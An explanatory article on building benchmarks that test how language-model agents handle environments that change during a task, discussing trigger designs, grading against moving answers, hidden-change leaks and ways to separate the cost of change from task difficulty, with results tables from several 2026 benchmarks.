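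If working servers fail at a constant rate, the drop in the weekly checks from 72.7% to 52.0% over eleven weeks means a loss of about 3% per week. If a task relies on four servers that fail independently, the chance of losing at least one is about 0.6% over an eight-hour run and 41% over a month. The figure for modified and deleted tools can't be converted to a rate because it compares first and last versions over an unknown period.

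So a realistic rate can make a test nearly useless. At 0.6%, a tester would need about 170 eight-hour runs to see one server disappear. It is better to make a change happen in most test runs and then weight the results by the realistic rate. In an invented example, an agent succeeds in 80% of runs without a lost server and 40% of runs with one. After weighting, its success rate would be 79.8% on eight-hour jobs and about 64% on month-long ones. A benchmark that reported only the 40% would greatly understate the agent's reliability on short jobs.

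Records are most likely to omit silent changes. *ParetoBandit* (2026), a system that chooses which language model should answer each request, has to deal with two kinds of drift. Providers change their prices, which customers can see on the bill, and they update their models without notice, possibly without a changelog entry. A rate based on published changes is therefore likely to be too low for silent changes. It may also be too high for changes that matter, since most changelog entries are irrelevant to any given task.

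### What changed tools did to agents

Liu and colleagues also tested how well agents work with changed tools. Old server versions often no longer run, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the code of 123 current servers. The model made one change per round, chosen from eleven kinds that reflect the historical record, and was told to keep existing functions working. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original servers and with the servers after three and five changes. DeepSeek-Chat, another language model, graded from 1 to 10 how well each agent fulfilled the task. These results are from July 2026, and newer models have since overtaken the leading ones.

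| Model | Original servers | After five changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 6.40 | 5.72 | −10.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| o3 | 5.79 | 5.07 | −12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
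| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.46 | 4.13 | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.93 | +2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

The top three models were practically tied on the original servers, but after five changes Claude Opus 4.6 was half a point ahead. Adding tools lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points on average, and editing tool descriptions lowered them by 0.81. Removing tools or parameters made little difference. In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool, it searched by city and found them all. The edited description included a note that station codes were available from another tool, so the agent looked up codes and searched only one pair of stations. Its score dropped to 5, although searching by city would still have worked.

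Liu and colleagues conclude that the changes disrupted workflows that had been stable. That is doubtful, because the servers changed between runs and each run started afresh with the current tool descriptions, so the agents had never seen the old versions. A simpler explanation is that the changed servers were harder to use for these tasks, which Liu and colleagues had written for the original servers and kept only if they were solvable there. Their test on real older versions of the servers supports this explanation. On 86 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 6.63 with the older versions and 7.56 with the current ones. If updates themselves were harmful, agents should have done better on the older versions. A mismatch between the task and the server seems to lower scores, whichever of the two is newer.

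Their combined score for adaptability penalizes improvement as much as decline, a flaw that other testers should avoid. The score is an agent's mean on a task over the three versions minus the standard deviation. An agent that scores 5, 5 and 8 therefore gets 4.3, while one that scores 5 every time gets 5.

### Changes that should not matter

A good test includes some changes that require little or no response. If every change in a test is important, an agent that starts over whenever anything looks different will score very well, even though it would waste most of its time in real use.

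Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) studied tools whose presentation changes while their function stays the same, in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*. In October 2026 they gave Qwen3.5-9B 300 requests that each required one tool call. They tested three interface changes, separately and together: adding outdated examples with old field names to the tool's description, renaming its fields, and offering a second tool with a similar description. The outdated examples lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and the renamed fields by 0.7, or only four and two requests respectively. The second tool lowered it by 4.7 points, nearly as much as all three changes together.

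MCPEvol-Bench also found that extra tools do the most harm. The two studies differ on descriptions, perhaps because Liu and colleagues' edits could suggest a different way of working, as with the station codes. Their tasks also involved about 26 tools each, which makes confusion more likely. On a second benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's score dropped only from 86.5% to 84.0%, so stronger models may have less trouble with such changes.

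The grader can create apparent changes in performance. Mistral-Small-3.2 appeared to improve from 74.0% to 77.7% when the interface changed, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that 15 of the 23 requests it newly got right had originally failed only because of formatting. As in MCPEvol-Bench, the model saw the current interface with every request. In a long run, an agent may instead rely on field names it read hours ago. A renamed field is then real drift, and the results probably understate the harm. To check that their changes were realistic, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared them with 11 entries from the Notion and Stripe changelogs. Six matched the edits to descriptions and fields, three resembled added tools, and two were larger reorganizations that the study didn't cover.

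DriftBench, which Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, introduced in May 2026, is the best model for choosing irrelevant changes. It concerns skills, which are documents that tell an agent how to do a recurring job such as deploying a service. The question is whether a change in the outside world has made a skill wrong. The benchmark covers eight types of drift:

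- moved web addresses
- new version numbers
- changed configuration
- migrated programming interfaces
- deprecated features
- changed data formats
- changed login methods
- updated dependencies

It has 174 changes that a language model generated and 107 real ones from package registries and changelogs. It also has 599 cases in which the skill remains correct. In 49 of them nothing changes, and in 300 only the formatting does. The other 250 are more useful because a real value changes without affecting the job. For example, an outdated version number is harmless in a comment but can break the procedure in an installation command.

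Fan and colleagues used DriftBench to test programs that monitor skills, rather than agents doing tasks. A monitor that checked every address and version number raised false alarms in 40% of the unchanged cases and caught 30% of the harmful changes. Their own monitor, SkillGuard, first identifies which values the job depends on. It raised no false alarms and, with Qwen3.6-Plus as its language model, caught 76% of the harmful changes. The claim of zero false alarms in 599 cases sounds a little stronger than it is, because more than half of those cases contain no changed value. The 250 difficult cases alone are consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%.

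Testers can use the same design for agents by pairing each significant change with an irrelevant one that is just as visible. In the purchasing example, D could change its phone number, A could redesign its invoices, or E could improve from 0 to 0.2 and still be worse than A. Some runs should contain no changes.

### Random timing

*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, defines concept drift as unforeseeable change, but the changes in a benchmark can easily become predictable. If one supplier always improves after order 400, an agent can buy from A for 400 orders and then try the others until it finds the new best one. On average it would collect 798.5 of the possible 800, even if it had no ability to detect that a supplier had changed. A developer could accidentally build in this strategy by tuning the agent on the benchmark. If the time of the change were drawn uniformly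 at random from the whole run, a single check after order 400 would come too early 60% of the time.

Drawing the time of the change evenly across the run still lets an agent partly predict it. If the agent knows that a change must come at some point in 1,000 orders, then after 900 orders without one, it can infer that the chance of a change at the next order has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Giving every order the same chance of a change avoids this, because the chance stays the same however long the agent has gone without one. With a chance of 1 in 500, about 14% of runs of 1,000 orders have no change, and these can serve as the unchanged runs. In another 3%, the first change comes in the last 100 orders, which may be too late to observe a recovery.

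The tester should also vary what changes. In Besbes and colleagues' proof, the best option is chosen at random in each period, so nothing the player learned earlier helps to find it. Wang and colleagues' AdaExploreBench varies its changes less. It includes only plausible changes that shift the best actions moderately, and every change has the same form, so an agent trained on the benchmark could learn to look for changes of that kind. Changes to prices, rules and interfaces in random order would be harder to anticipate. To keep the comparison fair, the tester should draw all the schedules of changes before any agent runs and give every agent the same set.

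## Making the change happen during the task

Software has to carry out the schedule of changes while the agent is working. It is easiest to start with a working task in a fixed environment, because the tester already knows that agents can solve it and that the grader accepts a correct solution. The tester then adds a change, checks that the old solution fails and a new one exists, and rewrites the grader to match.

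For example, an agent might have to buy 60 chairs as cheaply as possible. It compares prices, asks a manager to approve its choice, and places the order. Supplier A charges $90 per chair and supplier D charges $100. After the manager approves A, but before the agent orders, A's price rises to $120. An agent that still orders from A pays $1,200 more than it would have paid D.

### Writing down the change

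Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026) automated most of this work to build *STT-Arena*, a benchmark of 227 tasks in which something goes wrong partway through, such as a hotel booking that expires while the agent is still planning or a warehouse lockdown that stops deliveries. They collected user requests from three existing datasets and kept those that depend on stored data and on time or place. The language model Qwen-3.5-397B then wrote a small simulated system in Python for each request. They discarded systems whose tools returned errors or empty results in trial calls.

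The model then wrote a blueprint for each task before writing any code for the change. A blueprint contains the user's goal, the tool calls that would succeed if nothing changed, the condition that triggers the change, its effect, the state afterwards, and the steps needed to recover. It has to name the exact fields that change, with their old and new values. "Supplier A becomes unavailable" would be too vague, because the code could produce an error message, a missing entry or a stock level of zero, and an agent might handle one of these but not another.

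The tester also has to decide what stays the same. In the chair task, this includes whether the manager's approval still holds at $120 and whether switching to D needs a new approval. If the instructions don't make this clear, a sensible agent and the grader may disagree.

### Clock, step or state

STT-Arena describes a trigger as a condition c and an effect e. The condition takes the current state s and the current time and place x, and returns 0 or 1. Whenever c(s, x) = 1, the simulator replaces s with e(s). In the chair task, c becomes 1 when the manager has approved A and no order exists yet, and e sets A's price to $120.

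The condition could also be that the clock has reached 10:15, or that the agent has made 30 tool calls. The choice of condition affects which agents do well. Suppose three agents each have 60 small orders to place with a supplier whose price will jump. The table uses invented numbers to show how many orders each agent still has to place when the price jumps.

| Agent | Time per order | Tool calls per order | Clock: after 15 minutes | Step: after 30 calls | State: after 30 orders |
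|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30 seconds | 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Checks price and stock first | 30 seconds | 3 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Slow | 60 seconds | 1 | 45 | 30 | 30 |

Triggering the change by clock time exposes a slower agent to more of it, as real work would. But the score then mixes the agent's speed with its ability to cope with the change, and a busy server can shift the change to a different point in the task.

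A step trigger removes the effect of speed but favours agents that do a lot with each call. It therefore penalizes an agent that checks the price before every order, which is a flaw in a test of whether agents keep up with changes.

A state trigger makes the change at the same point in every agent's work, so it is the best choice for comparing how agents respond. It doesn't measure how often agents would meet such a change in practice, and an agent that takes an unexpected route may never set it off. To keep the change unpredictable, the tester should pick the milestone at random from several options.

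Hui and colleagues place each state trigger inside a tool that reads information, such as a lookup of opening hours, so the agent can see the change as soon as it happens. This keeps the tasks fair, but an agent that skips the lookup never encounters the change. The design also can't measure how long an agent would have continued without noticing the change.

### A simulation that keeps running

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in an environment where the clock keeps running as the model generates text. Most agent benchmarks pause the environment during that time. Gaia2 has 1,120 scenarios in a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, calendar and shopping. If a model takes 40 seconds to choose its next action, the simulated clock advances 40 seconds, and a message may arrive in the meantime. *ARE* (2025), Meta's paper on the underlying platform,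 explains that when an agent chooses to wait, the simulator skips from event to event, so a scenario that covers hours can run in minutes.

Each Gaia2 scenario is a graph of events in which an event can happen only after all the events it depends on. The designer can combine clock and state triggers, so that an event happens at a fixed time, a set delay after another event, or when a condition holds. For example, a ride can be cancelled only if the agent has booked one. In a conference talk, Froger and colleagues described an agent that has to schedule a call with Kaitlyn for the next morning and another with Adelaide for Friday. After the agent emails them the details, Adelaide cancels her call and Kaitlyn moves hers to Friday. The agent then has to correct the calendar and ask Adelaide for a new time.

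By default, Gaia2 notifies the agent of new emails, messages and calendar events. At the lowest notification setting, it passes on only the user's messages, and the agent has to check the inbox to learn of anything else. A tester can therefore make an announced change silent by altering one setting. In the default version, though, Gaia2 announces most changes of plan, and the user often includes instructions for handling them in the request ("If either reschedules, update the calendar"). The adaptability scores are better evidence that agents can follow such instructions than that they would notice a silent change.

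The published results cover models from 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, had the best overall score, 42.1%. On adaptability, it scored 40.4%, close to the 42.1% that Claude 4 Sonnet scored with extended thinking.

On the tasks with deadlines, which last at most five minutes, GPT-5 scored 0% and Claude 4 Sonnet, without extended thinking, scored 8.1%. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time the models spent generating text, GPT-5 rose to 34.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 26.7%, putting GPT-5 ahead. Anyone who uses a clock trigger should run the test both with and without counting generation time, because otherwise a score near zero could mean either that the agent can't do the task or that it is too slow.

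### Checking that the change does something

The tester can check whether a change ruins the original plan by recording the actions that solved the fixed task and replaying them with the change switched on. The replay should fail unless the change is meant to be irrelevant, in which case it should still succeed.

Hui and colleagues gave this job to two language-model agents. A planning agent writes a series of tool calls on the assumption that nothing will go wrong, and a checking agent runs them in the changing environment. According to the paper, the checking agent confirms that the change happens when the blueprint says it should, that it alters the right things, and that the original plan then fails. The instructions they published for the checking agent cover the first point but not whether the plan fails. A program would be safer for that last check, because it only has to run the original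 plan and apply the grader.

One of the paper's own examples shows how easily a change can fail to happen. An agent has to send insulin to a clinic, and the clinic is meant to shorten its opening hours after the vehicle has left. The trigger fires if the agent looks up the opening hours while the vehicle is on the road. But in the blueprint's normal plan, the agent looks up the hours only before dispatching the vehicle, so the change would never happen. The example illustrates an early stage of the process, and later checks may well have removed it.

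Robotics offers the best data on how often this occurs. In *DiMuRe*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed a simulated robot arm while it moved objects, for instance by making an object slip from its grip. They scheduled 801 disturbances in runs with the robot's original program, and 631 took place. Of the 801, they confirmed the intended physical effect in 105 and have no measurement for the other 696. The robot succeeded in all 90 runs with one type of disturbance, a bump to a nearby object, probably because the simulator never bumps the object closest to the gripper.

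Changes that don't happen make agents look more robust than they are. In a smaller test with a robot-control model called π0.5, Yi and colleagues planned to move the container that the robot was aiming for in 40 runs, but it moved in only 22. The robot succeeded in 36 of the 40 runs, compared with 39 of 40 when nothing moved. That is a drop of 7.5 percentage points over all the runs. If the three extra failures all came from the 22 runs in which the container moved, the drop there was about 14 points. (With so few failures, both figures are rough.)

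Leaving out the runs in which the change never happened can be misleading too. Suppose a weak agent fails before the trigger in 40 of 100 runs and succeeds in 45 of the other 60. A stronger agent reaches the trigger in 90 of 100 runs and succeeds in 63 of those. The stronger agent has a higher success rate across all runs (63% versus 45%), but a lower one across the runs that reached the trigger (70% versus 75%). The weak agent may have reached the trigger only in the easier runs. This problem affects any state trigger, so a tester should report both rates and the number of runs that reached the trigger.

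### Checking that a solution still exists

The most convincing proof that a task is still solvable is a working solution. In *EvoArena*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) require a reference solution that passes the tests for each version of the changing terminal tasks in their benchmark, and they repair or remove versions that fall short. Hui and colleagues write out the recovery steps for each solvable task and have people review the result, but they don't describe running a complete solution, so some tasks they intend to be solvable may be impossible.

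Thirty of their tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent should tell the user so. A single run can't prove that a task is impossible, but in a small simulator the tester can check every option and record which requirement it violates. For example, if the budget were $95 per chair, the tester would have to show that every supplier charges more than that after the change.

Benchmarks with impossible tasks also need solvable tasks that look similar at first. Otherwise, an agent can score well by giving up. An agent that declared all 227 STT-Arena tasks impossible would score 13.2%, slightly higher than the 12.9% that GPT-5.4-mini scored by making a real attempt.

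### Grading against a moving answer

In the chair task, ordering from A is correct until the price rises and wrong afterwards. The tester should therefore store each correct answer with the times at which it holds, and grade each action by the state of the environment when the agent took it. Grading only against the original answer key would fail an agent that switched to D after the rise, and grading only against the final prices would fail an agent that bought from A at $90 before it.

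A change can come too late for any agent to notice, such as a price increase one second before the order goes through. The simulated shop can handle this by rejecting orders placed at an outdated price, as many real shops do, or the grader can allow a short grace period.

Gaia2's grader works at the level of actions. Agents may read as much as they like, and the grader compares only the actions that change something with a list of correct ones. It checks four things:

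- The agent used the right tools the right number of times, with the right details. Identifiers must match exactly, while a language model judges free text such as emails.
- Each action came after the actions it depends on.
- Actions with a deadline fell within a set window around the expected time.
- No correct action is missing.

*ARE* explains why its evaluation checks more than the final state. An agent that puts a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it ends in the same state as one that gets it right the first time. The difference matters if the mistake is a payment or an email that the agent can't take back. STT-Arena grades its solvable tasks on the final state alone, so a harmful mistake along the way doesn't affect the score if the final state is correct.

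The drawback of this strictness is that the grader accepts only one set of actions, so an agent that sends the right text through the wrong messaging app fails. In a changing environment, the correct number of actions can also depend on timing. An agent that books early and has to rebook takes more actions than one that hadn't booked when the change happened. Gaia2 largely avoids this timing problem by tying changes to the agent's own earlier actions, so that every agent has the same repair to make.

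Froger and colleagues compared the grader's verdicts with human labels for 450 runs. The grader matched the labels in 98% of cases, and 99% of the runs it passed were real successes. A language model given the whole run and the same criteria matched the labels in only 72% of cases, and 53% of the runs it passed were real successes. Before this comparison, the developers had tested the grader on correct solutions altered in ways that should or shouldn't change its verdict. For the chair task, four scripted runs would be enough for a first check. The grader should accept an order from A before the price rise and an order from D after it, and reject an order from D before the rise and an order from A after it.

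### Leaks and replays

A change that the agent isn't told about can still leave traces that it finds. The code that makes the change may write "price updated" to a log, restart a service just beforehand, or give a file a new modification date. STT-Arena's simulated systems contain a variable that records whether the change has happened. Its agents can't read the variable because they can only call tools, but a coding agent with a terminal might be able to. The tester should keep the code that makes the change and its logs out of the agent's reach, then search everything the agent can read for mentions of the change. Traces that would exist in real life, such as the date on a price list, should stay.

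Simulated users can also reveal a change before it happens. In the insulin example, the simulated user's instructions state from the outset that the clinic closes early that day, so an agent that asks about the deadline at the start would learn of the change too soon. All the models that Hui and colleagues tested did worse without a simulated user. They attribute this to the loss of useful guidance, but losing these leaks could account for part of the drop.

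Live websites change for real and avoid such artificial traces, but they can't be replayed. Two agents tested a week apart may face different prices, and the tester can't rewind the site to see whether a failed run would have succeeded without the change. Tasks that alter the site are even harder to repeat, as *ARE* points out. Saved copies of pages help only while the agent stays on the recorded path. If the agent places an order that nobody placed during the recording, the copy has no saved response.

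A simulator solves most of this. ARE's environments behave identically when they start from the same state with the same random seed, and they log every event. The agent's choices and the speed of the model's servers still vary between runs, and server speed matters when the clock keeps running while the model responds. If a server fails or limits requests, Gaia2 pauses the simulation and then moves the clock forward by a simulated response time, so the agent doesn't miss a deadline because of the interruption.

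### What STT-Arena found

In May 2026, the best model on STT-Arena was Claude Opus 4.6, which solved an average of 35.39% of tasks over three runs. The table shows this average for each model. The last row shows a small model that Hui and colleagues trained on tasks from the same generator.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8 | 31.3 | 23.7 | 52.2 | 35.4 |
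| GPT-5.4 | 39.9 | 29.9 | 24.3 | 52.2 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.6 | 30.4 | 21.5 | 52.2 | 33.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.2 | 29.9 | 19.8 | 58.9 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6 | 27.9 | 15.8 | 63.3 | 32.2 |
| STT-Agent-4B | 29.1 | 19.9 | 14.1 | 64.4 | 27.2 |

First and fifth place are only about seven tasks apart, so the order of the leading models means little. Training raised STT-Agent-4B's overall score from 10.6% to 27.2%. More than two fifths of that gain came from the 30 impossible tasks, where its score rose from 10% to 64%. The model may have learned to recognize how this generator makes a task impossible, which would not help it much elsewhere.

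Low scores alone don't show that the changes caused them, since the tasks might be hard anyway. Hui and colleagues therefore removed the triggers and tested four models again. All four did better without the changes, and their ranking was different. But the grading checklists had to be rebuilt for the unchanging versions, so the comparison is better evidence that the changes lower scores than of how much they lower them. Some tasks may also be impossible by accident. Even when a task counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, the best model they tried solved fewer than half.

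By comparing successful and failed runs, Hui and colleagues identified three common failures, though they don't report how often each occurs.

The first failure is acting on outdated information. The example given is an agent that has to start irrigating a field at 07:00. It looks up the irrigation schedule, finds none under that name, and tries more than 20 other names instead of creating one. This is a poor illustration because nothing in the account shows that a schedule ever existed, so an agent could fail in the same way in a fixed environment.

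Agents also misread the cause of an error. One agent was booking a flight from Shanghai to Paris via Amsterdam when a new visa rule made the passenger ineligible for that route. The booking system reported this, but the agent kept reformatting the passenger number. It finally switched to a connection through Frankfurt, where the same rule applied.

Other agents adapt but don't check the result. In one task, the agent had to deliver 500 doses of vaccine. A cooling failure made the main warehouse's stock unusable, so the agent sent 320 doses from a second warehouse and declared the task complete. It never looked in a third warehouse, which had another 200. A grader that only checked whether the agent had responded to the change would have passed this run.

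### Changes between runs

In EvoArena, by contrast, the environment changes only between runs. Its terminal tasks start from 89 existing tasks, most of which have four later versions. In one task, the agent must always publish a web page on port 8080, but the deployment method, folder, permissions and rules for code branches change from version to version. Later versions keep the earlier changes unless a new one replaces them. Each version has its own tests, so the correct answer doesn't change while an agent is being graded. The benchmark measures whether experience from one version helps or hurts in the next, but not whether an agent would notice a change halfway through a job.

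Xu and colleagues report two scores. Step accuracy is the share of versions that the agent solves. For the terminal tasks, chain accuracy is the share of chains in which it solves every version. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 had a step accuracy of 62.8% and a chain accuracy of 31.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 53.8% and 39.3%. Gemini completed more chains despite solving fewer versions because its successes were concentrated in fewer tasks. The difference in chain accuracy is about seven chains, so it could be due to chance.

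Like pass^k, chain accuracy falls as the number of required successes grows. An agent that solves each version 62.8% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only 10% of five-version chains even if every version were identical. The drop from step to chain accuracy therefore doesn't show how much change hurts performance.

EvoArena also calculates chain accuracy differently for its software tasks, which follow the real history of code repositories. There, it is the share of a chain that the agent completes before its first failure. An agent that fails only the fourth of ten steps gets 30%, and one that fails only the tenth gets 90%. Under the rule for terminal tasks, both would get zero. After each software step, Xu and colleagues install the correct code rather than the agent's, so an early mistake doesn't affect later steps. This makes the steps easier to compare but hides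 how an agent's own errors build up over a long job. In the third part of EvoArena, which covers users' changing preferences, chains average only 1.6 questions, so chain accuracy is necessarily close to step accuracy.

Writing such versions by hand is slow. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, March 2026) introduces ProEvolve, a system that generates them automatically. It represents an environment as a graph whose nodes are kinds of data, such as an order number, and whose links are the tools that lead from one to another. A language model proposes an edit that adds a capability, creates a shortcut or removes something. To add "buy now, pay later" to a shop, for example, it has to add payment plans, rules on who qualifies and new checkout tools together. ProEvolve then generates the code and checks that the graph is consistent, the code runs and the result matches the intended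 change. Li and colleagues used it to produce 200 versions of an online shop and 20 of an airline booking system. Because tool names differ between versions, they grade an agent on the facts it obtains rather than the exact tools it calls.

They also found that memory methods designed for fixed environments often reduced the number of tool calls but also the share of tasks completed, because experience with an earlier version could mislead the agent. The same risk exists within a long run, and ProEvolve's versions could help test for it. A tester could start an agent on one version and switch to the next when a trigger occurs. The new version would have to include everything the agent had already done, such as the orders it had placed.

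## Separating the cost of change from ordinary difficulty

Suppose an agent succeeds in 86% of runs when nothing changes and in 61% when a rule changes halfway through. The agent may have missed the change. But the task may also be harder under the new rules, so that even an agent that worked under them from the start would fail more often. A tester who runs only these two versions can't tell how much of the 25-point drop comes from each cause.

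### Five versions of each task

The table shows five versions of the chair-buying task, in which supplier A's price rises above D's after the manager has approved A. The success rates are invented.

| Version | What happens | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No change | A charges $90 throughout | 86% |
| New rules from the start | A charges $120 throughout | 82% |
| Announced change | A's price rises to $120 after the approval, and a message tells the agent | 78% |
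| Silent change | A's price rises in the same way, without a message | 61% |
| Sham change | A's price list gets a new layout after the approval, but A still charges $90 | 84% |

The agent's full 25-point loss has three parts. It loses 4 points because the situation is harder (86 − 82). Prices stay the same throughout both of those versions, so the agent has nothing to notice or revise. It loses another 4 points when it has to switch partway, even with a message about the new price (82 − 78), and 17 more without the message (78 − 61).

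The sham change causes a 2-point drop, from 86 to 84, which is not included in the 25 points. The agent sometimes reacts to the sham change even though it doesn't affect the order, for instance by asking the manager for a new approval and missing the deadline.

Another agent might score 86%, 82%, 64% and 61% on the same versions, excluding the sham. It also loses 25 points, but 18 of them come from switching and only 3 from the missing message. This agent needs to get better at revising its plans. Better monitoring would do almost nothing for it, although it would help the original agent a lot.

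### What the subtraction assumes

The calculation works only if each version matches its label. Kadu, Gopal and Singh (2026) point out in *EnvOS* that a failed run may be due to a change that didn't happen as intended, an update that never reached the agent, or a grader that scored the run wrongly. Before any agent runs, their framework checks the change, the grader and whether the task can be solved. Afterwards, separate code re-checks each verdict using saved evidence.

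Small faults of this kind shift part of the measured loss from one cause to another. If the message failed to arrive in a tenth of the announced runs, their success rate would drop from 78% to 76.3%. The loss attributed to switching would rise from 4 points to 5.7, and the loss attributed to the missing message would fall from 17 to 15.3.

The versions also differ in how long the agent works under the new rules, which is the whole run if it starts under them but only half if they arrive midway. Suppose the two halves are equally hard, the agent must complete both, and success in one doesn't affect success in the other. Its chance of completing one half is then √0.86 under the old rules and √0.82 under the new ones, so an agent that switched perfectly would succeed in √(0.86 × 0.82), or 84%, of runs. Under these assumptions, the harder rules lower the success rate by 2 points, and switching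 lowers it by another 6. A tester can avoid this difference in exposure by giving a fresh agent the half-finished task at the change point, with a correct summary of the current state.

The losses may not be additive, either. A message interrupts the agent as well as informing it. The agent loses 2 points under the sham change, which requires no switching, so the interruption could account for up to half of the 4 points attributed to switching. If the new rules make the change harder to spot, some of the 17 points are due to the harder situation.

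Separate runs of the same task differ by chance even before anything changes, which makes the effect of a change harder to isolate. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) avoids this problem by continuing each run in three ways from the same history. The agents had three groups of interchangeable tools, and only one group was reliable at a time. Group A was reliable for the first 15 turns, followed by group B. After turn 40, A became reliable again in one branch, C became reliable for the first time in another, and B stayed reliable in the third.

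The branch without a change affects how the July 2026 results should be read. mimo-v2.5 directed 82% of its calls to the reliable group after the return to A, but only 40% when B stayed reliable, although B had already been working for 25 turns. Much of the 82% therefore probably reflects a lasting preference for A rather than quick adaptation. For deepseek-v4-pro, the share was 86% without a change, 53% after the return to A and 40% after the switch to C, as one would expect if the changes lowered the share.

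### When telling the agent helps

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran three of the five versions with a calendar, a task list and a mail client. Each service had two forms that differed in one detail, such as whether priority 1 or 4 was the highest. In one version, the agent completed a task and then a similar one on the same form of the service. In another, the service switched to its other form before the second task, without notice. In the third, the agent did only the second task.

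A November 2026 experiment tested six models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash. When the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, agents with valid experience succeeded in 100% of final tasks, those with no experience in 63%, and those with outdated experience in 23%. Not knowing the current rules therefore lowered the success rate by 37 percentage points, and relying on old ones lowered it by another 40.

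Xu and colleagues ran every change in both directions, so each version of the service came before the change as often as after it. Any difference in difficulty between the versions therefore cancels out and can't explain the 37-point gap. Other testers can do the same wherever a change is reversible, for instance by having A's price rise from $90 to $120 in half of the runs and fall from $120 to $90 in the other half.

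Announcing the update barely helped these agents, so they resemble the invented agent that loses 18 points by switching. But Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, found that telling agents about a change helped a great deal. They took terminal tasks, found an assumption behind a successful solution, and broke it, for example by making a folder read-only. In September 2026 they tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi-2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok-4.20 and Mistral-Large-3. On one of three task sets, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. When the instructions stated the change, without advice on how to handle it, the agents regained an average of 71.7% of what they had lost.

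Singh and colleagues call the drop the "adaptation gap", which slightly overstates what they measured, since the folder was read-only from the start of the run and the agent had never seen it otherwise. The gap includes the effects of a harder situation and of not knowing about it, but not the effect of having to abandon an approach that worked earlier in the run. This may be why the two studies disagree. An agent's own earlier success may outweigh a notice that things have changed, whereas Singh and colleagues' agents had only general assumptions to give up.

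Notices can also contain different amounts of information. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for testing decision-making algorithms in changing environments, lets the experimenter send no notice, a flag that some parameter has changed, or the flag plus the size of the change. An algorithm that plans ahead can also get an up-to-date model of the environment. For the chair-buying agent, the flag might be "a supplier has changed something", the flag plus the size might be "A's price has risen by $30", and the model might be a complete current price list. A tester who reports results for an announced change should include the wording of the announcement.

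Keplinger and colleagues conclude that detailed notices of a change generally help, but their results are mixed. In a game of balancing a pole on a cart whose physics kept changing, Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating possible futures, scored 703 with notices and 149 without. On a slippery bridge, AlphaZero averaged 0.60 with notices and a perfect 1.00 without. Although these are classical algorithms rather than language models, the loss in score from not being notified can evidently be negative, and a tester should report a negative value rather than round it up to zero.

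### AdaExploreBench

AdaExploreBench, the test with a hidden rule and an unannounced change, contains the versions with no change and with a silent change. It also measures how much of the agents' trouble has nothing to do with change. Each of its 256 episodes consists of 96 cases in 12 batches. A case might describe a factory order by eight measurements, of which only three affect which action is best. The hidden rule combines these three in one of four ways:

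- it adds them up with different weights
- it requires all of them to meet a condition
- it requires any one of them to meet a condition
- it checks them in order of priority

Before each batch, the agent can invent up to 16 cases and see the value of every action in each one. After the batch, it sees the value of the actions it chose. The rule changes after batch 5, 6 or 7.

The score gives partial credit for good actions that aren't the best. In one factory case, the four actions were worth 0.14, 0.5, −0.31 and −0.33. Choosing the action worth 0.14 earns 57% credit, because it covers 57% of the distance from the worst action to the best. Picking at random would earn 40% on average. If p is the agent's average credit over all cases and b is the average credit for random choices, then

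calibrated accuracy = (p − b) / (1 − b)

Wang and colleagues ran the benchmark in four settings. In the default setting, the rule changes, completed cases disappear from the agent's context, and the agent decides how many trial cases to invent. In the stationary setting, the rule stays the same. In the "evidence given" setting, the rule changes but completed cases stay in the agent's context. In the "forced probing" setting, the agent must invent a minimum number of trial cases before each batch. The table shows calibrated accuracy in October 2026.

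| Model | Default | Stationary | Evidence given | Forced probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3 | not run | not run | not run |
| GPT-6-Sol | 61.9 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 50.6 | 33.8 | 38.7 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 35.1 | 41.1 | 51.5 | 32.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 22.8 | 36.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 12.4 | 28.2 | 14.3 |
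| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 4.1 |

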